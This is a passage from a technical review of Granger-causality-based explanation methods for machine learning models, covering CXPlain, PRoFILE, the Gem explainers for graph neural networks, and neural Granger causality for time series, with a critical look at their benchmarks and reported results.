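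A simple fix is to replace the true class in the loss with the class that the model predicts, so that the score depends only on the model. Both versions of the two-class example then give shares of 0.83, 0.17 and 0. This also removes the need for labels, though each explanation takes p + 1 runs unless an explanation model learns the new shares. However, the score no longer measures whether an input made the model more accurate.

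Meeting the two conditions would not make masking a Granger test. If the rain-forecasting model reads only the left-hand barometer, masking gives that barometer all the credit. But the right-hand barometer has the same reading, which is enough to predict the model's output perfectly, so by Granger's definition the left-hand barometer does not cause the output.

Masking also does not create the information set "everything except input i", because the model processes a zero like any other value. The masked input may be unlike the training data, a problem that *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) describes for text. Schwab and colleagues had earlier listed it as a main drawback of LIME and SHAP. Determinism does not solve this problem. If masking part of a photograph with a black square changes the prediction, determinism guarantees that the square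 caused the change. But the cause may be that the training data contained no black squares, rather than that the model relied on what the square covered.

Masking with zero causes the opposite problem in handwritten digits, where zero is the colour of the background. Masking an empty region changes nothing, so its error increase is exactly 0. The region therefore gets no credit even when its emptiness matters, as with the open left side that distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

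### Scores for a patient called Hans

Schwab and Karlen limit the word "causal" in their title to an input's effect on the model's predictive performance. They warn that the associations CXPlain finds "do not in any way indicate that there is a causal relationship" between the variables in the real world.

Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*, showed what can happen when readers ignore the warning. They built a small causal model of patients in which age affects food habits and health, food habits affect health, and health affects mobility. One invented patient, Hans, is 93 years old, eats well, and has poor health and mobility. They trained ten CXPlain models on data from this causal model and used them to estimate how important each variable was to Hans's mobility.

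Age received the highest score, food habits came second and health came last, even though health is the only direct cause of mobility in the model. Age and food habits affect mobility only through health. The scores also have no sign, so they don't show that age made Hans's mobility worse while his diet made it better. Zečević and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the causal graph to produce a sentence: Hans's mobility is bad because of his bad health, which is mostly due to his age, although his food habits are good.

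Their comparison is uneven, because their method receives the causal graph and CXPlain cannot use one. It does show that calling the scores causal explanations encourages readers to misinterpret them. The low score for health is puzzling even if the scores are not read as causal. Once Hans's health is known, his age adds no further information, so a Granger comparison with retrained predictors should credit health and give age a score close to zero. A masked model can rank age above health if it learned to use age as a stand-in for health, or the explanation models may simply have predicted the shares badly. We cannot tell from the scores alone which of these happened.

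### Uncertainty from an ensemble

An explanation model can be wrong about the shares, and a single set of scores doesn't show when. Schwab and Karlen therefore trained several models using the bootstrap, a standard method for estimating uncertainty. They drew N cases at random with replacement from the N training cases, trained an explanation model on this sample, and repeated the process M times. The score of an input is the median of its M scores. The interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a 90% confidence interval, and its width measures the uncertainty.

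The shares need computing only once for the whole ensemble, but each model has to be trained separately. If each takes 289 seconds, as the simpler of the two digit explainers did, training an ensemble of 100 takes about eight hours.

To check the intervals, Schwab and Karlen ranked the pixel groups of 100 unseen digits by the explanation model's scores and again by how much the target model's confidence fell when each group was masked. The difference between a group's two ranks is its rank error. If the intervals are informative, they should be wider where rank errors are larger. Among the top 2.5% of pixels by measured effect, interval widths correlated with rank errors significantly more than random numbers did, even with only 5 models in the ensemble. With 100 models, the correlation was significantly higher.

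This result is useful, but the intervals measure only variation among the M explanation models, which all learn from shares computed with the same masking rule and the same target model. If zero masking gives misleading shares, the explanation models can all reproduce them, and the interval can be narrow despite the error.

### Digits, gorillas and zebras

The main experiments used two image classifiers. The first distinguished handwritten 8s from 3s in the MNIST collection and was right on 99.85% of test images. The second distinguished gorillas from zebras in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and was right on 96.73%. Schwab and Karlen divided every image into a grid of 14 by 14 blocks. For each classifier, they took 100 test images, masked the blocks that each method ranked highest, and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. They masked the top 10% of blocks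 in each digit, about 20, and the top 30% in each photograph, about 59.

Confidence was measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the classifier's probability for the class. A fall in p from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the log-odds by 2.20, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers them by 0.81. A larger drop in log-odds indicates a better explanation.

CXPlain did about as well on the digits as DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP that works only for neural networks. On the photographs, it did significantly better than LIME, the best of the other methods. Two simple gradient methods did poorly on both sets of images. CXPlain's explanations of the digits were significantly better when the explanation model was a U-net, a network built to label every part of an image, than when it was a plain multilayer network. Once trained, CXPlain was about as fast as the gradient methods and much faster than LIME and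 SHAP.

Schwab and Karlen took the absolute value of every score to put all methods on the same scale, which probably favoured CXPlain. LIME and SHAP give negative scores to regions that count against the predicted class. With absolute values, a region at −0.3 ranks above one at +0.2, and masking it makes the classifier more confident, which lowers the method's result. CXPlain's scores are never negative, so the conversion doesn't change them.

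Schwab and Karlen also compared the heat maps by eye. In one photograph, LIME and SHAP assigned considerable importance to the wall behind a gorilla, while CXPlain highlighted mainly the gorilla. They counted this in CXPlain's favour, and they may be right, but what a person finds important in a photograph is poor evidence of what a model uses. Zebras and gorillas tend to appear in front of different backgrounds, and a classifier can learn to use the background. If this one did, the maps that highlighted the wall were the more accurate explanations.

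Schwab and Karlen also ran a smaller test on text, which they judged only by inspection. The target model was a random forest that classified Twitter messages as positive or negative with 76% accuracy. Instead of masking a word, they deleted it from the message. This suits a model that only counts words, because a message with one word fewer is still an ordinary message. The explanation model gave high scores to words with positive or negative connotations.

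Although CXPlain takes its definition of importance from Granger, none of the experiments used a time series. They therefore don't show how CXPlain handles an input that carries almost the same information as the inputs one time step before and after it.

### A deletion test for a method trained on deletions

A more basic weakness of the image experiments is that the test closely matches what CXPlain is trained to predict. CXPlain learns to predict which blocks raise the log loss most when masked, and the test masks the blocks it chose and records the drop in log-odds. Both quantities depend only on the probability p of the true class, so when one block is masked, a larger rise in log loss always goes with a larger drop in log-odds. An explanation model that reproduced positive shares perfectly would therefore pick the single block that scores best on this test in every image, whether or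 not masking is a good way to measure importance.

The check on the uncertainty intervals is circular in the same way, because its "true" ranking comes from the effect of masking each pixel group. It tests whether the ensemble's uncertainty reflects its errors in reproducing its training targets, but not whether those targets measure importance correctly.

The main test is less circular than that, because it masks 20 or 59 blocks at once, and blocks interact. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) includes a method that scores each part of an image by removing that part alone. The method did badly when many parts were deleted together. On photographs its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.917, against 0.691 for a network trained to output Shapley values. On X-ray images the scores were 0.694 and 0.307. This is probably because neighbouring parts of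 an image show much the same thing, so losing any one of them matters little and the scores the method gives them are mostly noise.

A fairer assessment of CXPlain adds a test it was not trained for. *FastSHAP* (2021), which introduced another network that produces explanations in a single pass, used two such tests. The exclusion test masks the most important pixels first and tracks the log-odds of the predicted class as more pixels are masked. The inclusion test starts from a fully masked image and reveals the most important pixels first. The score for each test is the area under the resulting curve, which for a good explanation is low for exclusion and high for inclusion.

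| Method | CIFAR-10, exclusion | CIFAR-10, inclusion | Imagenette, exclusion | Imagenette, inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXPlain | 8.34 | 4.02 | 9.13 | 4.33 |
| KernelSHAP | 9.88 | 5.36 | 10.68 | 5.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.99 | 4.30 | 11.19 | 4.47 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that works for any model, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. On both collections, CXPlain clearly beat KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad at exclusion, the test that resembles its training. It did clearly worse than KernelSHAP at inclusion and slightly worse than SmoothGrad, though the confidence intervals for CXPlain and SmoothGrad overlap.

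This pattern would be expected if CXPlain's success comes partly from the choice of test. Masking one input at a time measures what the model loses when all the other inputs are still present. It does not measure whether a few inputs are enough on their own, which is what the inclusion test requires. Shapley values average over both situations. FastSHAP's designers had a reason to favour their own method, but no obvious reason to favour KernelSHAP over CXPlain, which makes this part of their comparison more credible than a comparison of their own method with its rivals.

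It is still unclear why CXPlain's exclusion results were good when one-at-a-time removal did so badly in the vision-transformer experiments. Averaging may be part of the reason, because an explanation model trained on thousands of noisy shares learns what they have in common. It could therefore rank the parts of an image better than that image's noisy shares alone.

Research on fast explanations has since moved towards Shapley values. *CoRTX* (2023) trains an explainer that needs few ready-made explanations, and its image experiments use FastSHAP, not CXPlain, as the learned baseline. In top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-10, CoRTX scored 0.373 on exclusion and FastSHAP scored 0.420. On inclusion, the two were within each other's margins. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) also compares its results with FastSHAP's on CIFAR-10, and reports more accurate Shapley values from models that produce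 them together with the prediction. The AME had the same design but defined importance differently.

### Estimating the loss instead of the shares

Like CXPlain, PRoFILE, a method by Thiagarajan and colleagues, measures an input's importance by how much the error increases when that input is masked. But its second network learns from labelled training cases to estimate the target model's loss from that model's internal activations. PRoFILE can therefore explain a new case without a label, by masking each input in turn and comparing the estimated loss with and without the mask.

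Each PRoFILE explanation takes about p runs, while CXPlain needs one pass. But PRoFILE lets the user change the masking rule at any time, whereas CXPlain needs a new explanation model for every rule. PRoFILE in this form also lacks an important advantage of CXPlain, the ability to explain a model that already exists, because its loss estimator trains together with the target model and changes that model's parameters.

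Thiagarajan and colleagues trained the estimator in two ways. The first, contrastive training, compares pairs of cases and penalises the estimator for putting their losses in the wrong order. Its scores can rank inputs but cannot give meaningful shares, because the training preserves the order of the losses but not their scale. The second method runs the target model several times with randomly chosen units switched off and penalises estimates that fall outside the range of the results. The two methods worked about equally well.

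In deletion tests on six data sets, including handwritten digits, playing cards and CIFAR-10, PRoFILE caused larger drops in log-odds than LIME, SHAP and CXPlain. CXPlain did significantly worse despite its similar objective. PRoFILE also did better on data that differed from the training data. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage such as noise or blur, it led on every type of damage except glass blur, where the scores were comparable. These results come from PRoFILE's designers, and the deletion test favours their method for the same reason it favours CXPlain. PRoFILE also has the advantage of masking the case it explains, while CXPlain predicts the effect of masks it never applied to that case.

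The estimator's sensitivity to unusual data is also less of an advantage than it seems. Thiagarajan and colleagues showed that the estimated loss rises steadily as damage to an image gets worse, and presented this as evidence of robustness. But masking also damages the image, so the estimated loss may rise because the masked input was useful or because the masked image looks unusual, and the score does not separate the two.

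An estimator without labels can also miss an important input. Suppose that masking the left-hand strokes of an 8 turns it into a clean 3. The target model now confidently predicts a 3, and a good loss estimator, given only the masked image, predicts a small loss. The estimated increase in error is therefore close to zero, even though the original prediction depended on those strokes. CXPlain's shares avoid this problem because they are computed with the true label of the original image, and a confident prediction of 3 for an image labelled 8 has a very large loss.

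## Granger-based explanations of graph neural networks

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds, and predicts a label for one node or for the whole graph. It computes a description of each node from its neighbours' descriptions, so its prediction depends on which nodes are connected. An explanation of a prediction is usually a subgraph containing the edges that mattered most.

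CXPlain trained a second model to predict how much masking each input would raise the target model's error. Lin, Lan and Li (2021) applied the same idea to graphs in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*. In their method, Gem, the inputs are edges and the second model outputs a subgraph.

### How Gem finds the edges that matter

Gem starts with the part of the graph that can influence the prediction. A GNN with three layers passes information along at most three edges, so for a single node this is everything within three steps of it. Gem deletes each edge e of this part, G, runs the target GNN again and computes the error increase

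Δε(e) = L(y, f(G without e)) − L(y, f(G)).

Here f is the target GNN, y is the true label and L is the loss function from the GNN's training.

Lin and colleagues recognised that the effects of different edges are not independent, so Gem goes through the edges a second time instead of simply keeping those with the highest scores. It works from the lowest score to the highest, deleting each edge from what is left of the graph. Gem restores an edge only if deleting it raises the loss, and records the rise as the edge's weight. It then drops the edges with the lowest weights until only K remain. Gem can also require the remaining edges to form one connected piece, which suits molecules because a chemist would expect the explanation to be a functional group.

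Lin and colleagues use these subgraphs as training targets and call them the ground truth, but the subgraphs depend on the true label. If the GNN misclassifies a molecule, the second pass discards the edges that support the wrong prediction and keeps those that support the correct class, so the subgraph does not explain the GNN's prediction.

The generator is itself a small GNN. It gives each node a vector of 16 numbers and scores each edge by the dot product of its two nodes' vectors, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Training brings these scores close to the recorded weights. When the prediction concerns a single node, the generator receives each node's distance from that node instead of the usual node features. After training, it scores the edges of a new graph in one pass, as CXPlain's explanation model does.

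### Accuracy and running time

Lin and colleagues used two artificial data sets and two real ones. BA-Shapes attaches 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph, and the GNN predicts each node's position in a house. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node rings to a tree, and the GNN predicts whether a node belongs to a ring. Mutag contains 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, and NCI1 contains 4,110 compounds screened for activity against cancer cells.

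Explanation accuracy is the share of cases in which the GNN makes the same prediction from the subgraph alone as from the full graph. The main comparison methods were GNNExplainer, which searches for a subgraph separately for each prediction, and PGExplainer, which trains an explainer on the target GNN's internal representations of nodes.

| Data set | Edges kept | Gem | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
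|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 5 | 93.4% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| BA-Shapes | 9 | 99.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Tree-Cycles | 6 | 86.1% | 14.3% | 94.4% |
| Tree-Cycles | 10 | 95.4% | 96.1% | 89.4% |
| Mutag | 15 | 66.3% | 67.1% | – |
| Mutag | 30 | 83.4% | 80.9% | – |
| NCI1 | 15 | 56.9% | 59.3% | – |
| NCI1 | 30 | 72.8% | 72.0% | – |

Gem was clearly better than GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes but about level with it on the molecules. Lin and colleagues report a 30% improvement over GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes with five edges, but the improvement is 13%. The 30% figure fits the comparison with PGExplainer.

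With 15 edges, the training targets had an accuracy of 90.7% on Mutag and 82.0% on NCI1, about 25 percentage points more than the generator's subgraphs. This is partly because the search for a target uses the GNN and the true label for each molecule. The search took only 90 seconds for 1,000 Mutag molecules, so anyone who can wait a tenth of a second per molecule would probably do better to run the deletions directly, with the predicted class in place of an unknown label. The generator's advantage is speed. On the artificial data sets it took 0.5 milliseconds per explanation, compared with about 7 for PGExplainer and more than 200 for GNNExplainer.

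Explanation accuracy tests whether a subgraph is enough for the prediction, not whether the GNN relied on it. Lin and colleagues' evidence for reliance was mainly visual examples. In one, Gem recovers a whole house while GNNExplainer includes a node outside it. The whole house is not necessarily the right explanation, though, because *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that for several types of node, the square or the triangle inside the house was enough for the correct prediction.

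Another picture shows a harmless molecule whose subgraph the GNN also classifies as harmless, with a probability of 0.82. This is weak evidence that the subgraph explains the prediction. A GNN can learn to predict one class by default unless it finds signs of the other, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes, and no particular edge explains a default prediction.

### Edge-deletion scores as "real" explanations

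*ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) also trains a generator on edge-deletion scores, but scores each edge only once, by masking it and recording the change in the GNN's predicted probability. It treats the resulting ranking as the "real" explanation. These scores do not use the true label, so they avoid Gem's problem with misclassified graphs, but they also leave out prediction error, which Granger's definition compares.

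A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the "real" explanations from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce explanations that the discriminator misclassifies as real. Adversarial training alone produced subgraphs that did not preserve the GNN's predictions well enough, so Li and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the GNN's outputs on the full graph and the subgraph. The earlier subgraphs fell short either because the generator imitated the deletion scores poorly or because even accurate imitations of those scores were not good explanations.

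On BA-Shapes with five edges, the method reached an accuracy of 79.4%, well below Gem's 94.1%. With nine edges it reached 100% against Gem's 97.1%, but every score in this test is a multiple of 1/34, so the difference is probably a single node. The method did better than Gem on the molecule datasets. When the subgraph kept half of the edges, its accuracy was 61.8% against Gem's 57.4% on Mutag, and 65.7% against 56.5% on NCI1.

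Li and colleagues also reported how much accuracy fell when only the explanation remained. For each data set, this fall and the accuracy add up to the same total (0.871 on Mutag) for every method and subgraph size, so the two figures report the same measurement. The constant total also suggests that "accuracy" here measures how often predictions match the true labels, although the paper defines it as agreement with the GNN's original prediction.

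The only direct check of the explanations was a visual comparison on two molecules. Li and colleagues argued for their method on the grounds that its subgraph looked most like the "real" one, but the generator had learned from explanations of that same kind.

### Explaining suspected fraud

Nguyen, Boersma and Acar (2025), in *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks*, applied edge deletion to Bitcoin payments. Their data set, Elliptic++, links about 204,000 transactions to 823,000 wallets. Only 2% of each are labelled as fraud, and most have no label. Their classifier, SAGE-FIN, is semi-supervised. It learns the structure of the network from all the nodes and learns to recognise fraud from the labelled ones. To explain a prediction, they use an algorithm adapted from Gem, but without a generator. It deletes each edge within four steps of the node in turn, and keeps the ten edges that form a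 connected subgraph and whose deletion raises the loss most.

Nguyen and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged nodes that are fraudulent) and recall (the share of fraudulent nodes that the model flags). They reported F1 scores for SAGE-FIN of 0.806 on wallets and 0.807 on transactions. Each score is higher than both the precision and the recall they reported, which is arithmetically impossible. The reported precision and recall give F1 scores of 0.788 and 0.772. A random forest scored 0.872 on wallets and 0.899 on transactions.

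Nguyen and colleagues tested the explanations on only two nodes. A wallet's predicted probability of fraud was 0.84 with all its edges and 0.891 with only the ten selected edges. For a legitimate transaction, the predicted probability of being legitimate rose from 0.83 to 0.91. They write that this "proves" that the ten edges primarily drove the decision, but it doesn't, because they did not try ten random edges, or none. A node keeps its own features when its edges are removed, and the random forest's results suggest that features alone identify most fraudulent wallets.

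### What is left of Granger's idea

Nguyen and colleagues give the usual time-series definition of Granger causality, but their explainer, SAGE-FIN, does not use the order of events. The Elliptic++ dataset covers 49 time steps, two weeks apart, but because SAGE-FIN does not use them, a later payment can count as a cause of an earlier transaction's fraud label. They acknowledge that they leave out time and that Granger causality rests on correlation.

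The bonds of a molecule have no time order, so the only order is from the GNN's input to its output. As with CXPlain, that order gives no information about causes in the world. *CIDER* (2024) separates explaining a phenomenon from explaining a given GNN, and holds that explaining a phenomenon requires intervening on the edges. Gem intervenes on the GNN's input, not on a molecule.

These explanations keep only one part of Granger causality, the comparison between a prediction with some information and a prediction without it. Deleting an edge changes even that comparison, as masking does in CXPlain. If one bond is deleted from a molecule, the GNN receives a different molecule, in which the two atoms are not bonded, rather than the same molecule with less information about it.

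An edge's measured importance also depends on how the edge is removed. Suppose a node averages messages of 6, 4 and 2 from three neighbours, which gives 4. Deleting the edge that carries the 4 leaves an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, so the edge seems irrelevant. Keeping the edge but setting its message to zero gives (6 + 0 + 2)/3 ≈ 2.67, so the edge seems important.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, studied both kinds of removal on nine data sets. They proved that the two are equivalent for GNNs that simply add up messages, and found the same in their experiments. For GNNs that rescale messages by the number of neighbours or by attention, the comparison between two edge rankings depended on the kind of removal in 10 of 11 cases. In nine of those, each ranking did better on the kind of removal that had produced it. Di Mauro and colleagues do not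 claim that either kind is correct.

Retraining comes closer to Granger's comparison. *GInX-Eval* (2023) removes the edges that an explainer ranks highest, retrains the GNN, and measures how much accuracy drops. On four real data sets, accuracy dropped very little. This indicates that the other edges and the node features carried much of the same information, so the original GNN may still have used the removed edges.

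### Two paths that each suffice

Such redundancy can make edge-by-edge deletion fail completely. Suppose a GNN predicts whether person T is at risk of an infection that person S has. S has met A and B, and both have met T, so the graph has four edges: S–A, A–T, S–B and B–T. The GNN gives "at risk" a probability of 0.95 if at least one path connects S to T, and 0.05 otherwise. T is in fact at risk.

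| Edges deleted | Probability of "at risk" | Log loss | Δε |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.051 | |
| Any single edge | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Both edges of one path | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0 |
| One edge from each path | 0.05 | 2.996 | 2.944 |

Every edge scores 0, although the prediction depends entirely on these four edges. The fraud explainer, which records only edges that raise the loss, would return nothing. Li and colleagues' method would rank all four edges equally.

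Gem's second pass avoids this. If it tests S–A first, deleting that edge does not raise the loss, so the edge stays deleted, and A–T can then be deleted too. Only one path is left, and deleting either of its edges raises the loss by 2.944. The training target is therefore one complete path, which depends on the order in which the edges are tested.

The generator cannot reproduce that choice. A and B are the same distance from T and have the same connections, so the generator must give S–A the same score as S–B, and A–T the same score as B–T. If the edges at S score differently from the edges at T, the two highest-ranked edges are both at S or both at T, so they do not connect S to T.

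He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, compared explanation methods on a similar infection task but included only nodes with a single shortest path from an infected node, "to avoid ambiguity". They acknowledge that scoring edges individually can miss dependencies between them. These dependencies also occur outside artificial examples. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025) reports tests on a particle-physics GNN that support the view that its many redundant edges limit explanations based on masking.

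### Removing edges in groups or adding them in sequence

Deleting edges in pairs solves the example, since four of the six possible pairs break both paths. But a graph with 30 edges has 435 pairs, and if there were three alternative paths, the search would have to test 4,060 triples.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, reduce the number of deletions by dividing the graph into groups around its best-connected nodes. They then delete each group as a whole and each edge between groups, and keep those whose deletion changes the output more than deleting a single edge does on average. They report better results than existing methods on several data sets. However, the groups depend only on the shape of the graph, not on what the GNN has learned. Deleting a group reveals the redundancy only if it breaks both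 paths, because the score is still 0 if it breaks just one.

Other methods build the explanation one edge at a time. *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) measures each edge's effect given the edges already chosen, and *GISExplainer* (2024) starts from an empty subgraph and repeatedly adds the connected edge that most increases the subgraph's importance. In the example, whichever edge is chosen first adds nothing, and the edge that completes its path gets all the credit. With longer paths, several edges in a row would add nothing, so these methods would have no basis for choosing among them. Shapley values do not depend on the order and give each of the four edges 2.944/4 = 0.736.

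The right explanation is also unclear. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) requires an explanation to be both sufficient and necessary for the prediction. Each path in the example is sufficient, but neither is necessary. The smallest subgraph that meets both conditions has three edges. Two form a complete path, and the third is included only because deleting it breaks the other path.

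## Forecasting networks trained to select their inputs

CXPlain and Gem train a second model to explain one that is already trained. In time-series forecasting, where Granger's idea began, researchers have instead trained the forecaster itself to select its inputs. Training adds a penalty for every series the network uses, so a series should remain only if its past improves the forecast by more than the penalty. The selected inputs form a graph with an edge from one series to another wherever the first helps predict the second.

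### One network for each series

Tank, Covert and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality*, start from p series in which every new value is a function of the past plus noise:

xᵢ(t) = gᵢ(past of x₁, …, past of xₚ) + eᵢ(t).

Under this definition, series j is Granger non-causal for series i if changing the past of series j never changes the output of gᵢ, the function that relates series i to the past of all the series. Granger instead compared forecast errors. The two approaches usually agree, because a forecast that leaves out a series gᵢ depends on will have larger errors, unless the missing information can be recovered from the other series.

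Tank and colleagues train a separate network for each series. A shared network mixes all the inputs in the same hidden units, which makes it hard to remove series j from one forecast and keep it in another. Their simpler design, the cMLP (component-wise multilayer perceptron), receives the last K values of every series. Its first layer computes

h(t) = σ(W₁x(t−1) + … + W_K x(t−K) + b),

where x(t−k) lists the values of all p series k steps earlier, each W is a matrix of weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Column j of each matrix holds the weights on series j at that lag. If column j is zero in all K matrices, the network multiplies every past value of series j by zero. The later layers receive only h(t), so the forecast cannot depend on series j.

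Let Gⱼ stand for all the first-layer weights on series j, at every lag, and ‖Gⱼ‖ for the square root of the sum of their squares. Training minimises

Σₜ (xᵢ(t) − gᵢ(t))² + λ(‖G₁‖ + … + ‖Gₚ‖),

where gᵢ(t) is the network's forecast. A larger λ leaves fewer series in the forecast. Tank and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means picking the value that forecasts best on data held out from training.

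### Why whole groups of weights reach zero

A penalty on squared weights makes them small but rarely zero, because its pull weakens as they shrink. The norm ‖Gⱼ‖ is not squared, so its pull stays constant. Tank and colleagues train with proximal gradient descent, which follows each ordinary gradient step of size γ by multiplying every group by

max(0, 1 − γλ/‖Gⱼ‖).

Suppose γλ = 0.1. A group with weights 0.3 and 0.4 has a norm of 0.5, so the weights shrink by a fifth to 0.24 and 0.32. A group with weights 0.03 and 0.04 has a norm of 0.05, so its weights become exactly zero. They can become nonzero again later only if the gradient of the squared error with respect to them has a norm above λ.

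A series has no effect on the forecast if its weights are zero, but it can also have no effect when they are not. For example, two hidden units can receive series j with identical weights and enter the forecast with opposite signs, so their contributions cancel. Tank and colleagues expect the penalty to discourage this, since cancelling weights add to the penalty without improving the forecast.

The sizes of the remaining weights are harder to interpret, because the penalty covers only the first layer. If σ is roughly linear over the range in use, halving the first-layer weights and doubling those of the next layer leaves the forecast almost unchanged but halves the penalty. A small first-layer weight may therefore belong to an important series. Tank and colleagues nevertheless used these sizes as edge strengths when applying their method to recordings of people exercising. They found edges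 in both directions between the right and left knees, which seems plausible, but nobody knows the true graph for those data.

### Selecting lags

The group penalty treats all lags alike. To find out how far back a series matters, Tank and colleagues replace ‖Gⱼ‖ with a hierarchical penalty, a sum of K norms. The first norm covers the weights at all lags, the second covers lags 2 to K, and so on until the last covers lag K alone. With K = 3, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the norms of the weights at the three lags, the penalty is

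√(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) + √(w₂² + w₃²) + w₃.

Weights with a norm of 1 add 1 to the penalty if they are all at lag 1, but 3 if they are all at lag 3, so distant lags drop out first. Once the network uses lag 3, small weights at lags 1 and 2 add almost nothing to the penalty, so the network tends to keep every lag up to some cut-off. The cut-off shows the longest useful lag, but not whether the shorter ones matter. With a third penalty, which combines a norm for the whole series with one for each lag, the network can keep lag 3 and drop lags 1 and 2.

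Tank and colleagues also built a cLSTM, which is based on a recurrent network. It carries a memory from step to step and needs no maximum lag. A zero column in its input weights removes a series at every lag, but the weights do not show which lags matter. *Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs* (Poonia, Divo and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer recurrent network to capture longer-range relations.

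### Benchmarks with a known graph

Since the true graph of real series is rarely known, researchers mostly test these methods on simulations:

- In a linear autoregression, each value is a weighted sum of past values plus noise. The nonzero weights are the true edges.
- Lorenz-96 is a simplified model of the atmosphere, with p variables arranged in a ring. Each changes at the rate (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂)xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F, so it has four causes, including itself. A larger forcing constant F makes the system more chaotic.
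- Simulated brain signals imitate functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records blood oxygen in different regions of the brain. The recordings are short and the true graph has few edges.

The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so a random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Suppose a method gives two true edges the strengths 0.9 and 0.4, and three false edges 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The true edge is stronger in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Computing AUROC does not require deciding which edges to accept.

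Tank and colleagues report that on Lorenz-96 with 20 series and 1,000 time steps, the cMLP had an AUROC of 0.984 at F = 10 and 0.955 at F = 40, while the cLSTM had 0.960 and 0.944. With 250 steps, the cMLP fell to 0.866 and 0.840, and the cLSTM to 0.813 and 0.751. On a linear autoregression with one lag and 1,000 steps, the cMLP scored 0.984 and the cLSTM 0.976.

In a separate Lorenz-96 test with F = 20 and 750 steps, raising the maximum lag from 5 to 20 lowered the AUROC of the group penalty from 0.881 to 0.805, but that of the hierarchical penalty only from 0.955 to 0.952. The hierarchical penalty favours recent values, however, which suits Lorenz-96 because the system's next state depends only on its current one.

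These scores depend heavily on the settings. An earlier version of the paper, *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank, Shojaie and colleagues, 2018), reported 0.761 for a cLSTM with 10 hidden units at F = 10 and 500 steps. The later version reported 0.934 with 100 hidden units.

Tank and colleagues also tested a method closer to Granger's original comparison. They trained one LSTM on all the series and others with each series left out in turn, then scored each series by how much the loss rose without it. The method's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51 in every setting, no better than guessing. They attribute this to overfitting and to the remaining series making up for the missing one.

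Overfitting is the better explanation for the linear data, where the series are nearly independent and can hardly replace each other. Each true coefficient is 0.1, so removing one cause raises the best achievable error variance by only about 0.1² = 1%. Differences between two training runs can easily be larger than that. Removing an input and retraining can still work on other data. A linear autoregression with F-tests, the standard form of Granger's comparison, later scored 0.940 on Lorenz-96 at F = 10.

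### GVAR, a sum with changing coefficients

That later result comes from Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. Their own method, GVAR (generalised vector autoregression), keeps the form of a linear autoregression but lets a neural network compute the coefficients:

x(t) = Ψ₁(x(t−1)) x(t−1) + … + Ψ_K(x(t−K)) x(t−K) + e(t).

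Each Ψₖ is a network that takes the values of all p series at lag k and outputs a p × p matrix of coefficients. The entry in row i, column j is the coefficient on series j in the forecast of series i. Multiplying each coefficient by the past value it applies to gives contributions that add up to the forecast at that step.

Training minimises a loss with three parts:

- The first is the mean squared forecast error.
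- The second is λ times the average over time of ½ Σ|ψ| + ½ Σψ², where the sums run over all the coefficients ψ. It pulls unneeded coefficients towards zero.
- The third is γ times the mean squared change in the coefficients from one step to the next. If this change were zero, GVAR would behave as a linear autoregression on the training data.

A user can plot a coefficient over time to see when a series raised or lowered the forecast. Marcinkevičs and Vogt tested the signs of GVAR's coefficients on a simulation in which prey increase the number of predators and predators reduce the number of prey. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true edges found and the share of false edges rejected. GVAR scored 0.932 for positive effects and 0.999 for negative ones. The cMLP, using the signs of its averaged weights, scored 0.889 and 0.846.

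The coefficient's sign can still mislead at a single step. Marcinkevičs and Vogt define a positive effect as one where a higher past value raises the next value of the other series, but a positive coefficient only means that the past value and its contribution to the forecast have the same sign. If the coefficient on x is 3 − x, for example, raising x from 2 to 2.5 lowers the contribution from 2 to 1.25, even though the coefficient is positive at both points (1 and 0.5).

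A zero coefficient also does not prove that GVAR ignores a series. In Lorenz-96, GVAR could use xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂ as the coefficient on xᵢ₋₁ and give xᵢ₊₁ and xᵢ₋₂ coefficients of zero. The forecast would depend on all three series, but only xᵢ₋₁ would appear in the explanation. The selector networks that Jethani and colleagues studied could leave out the troponin test in the same way. GVAR's high scores on Lorenz-96 suggest that this did not happen there, but the model's design does not prevent it.

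### Choosing a threshold by reversing time

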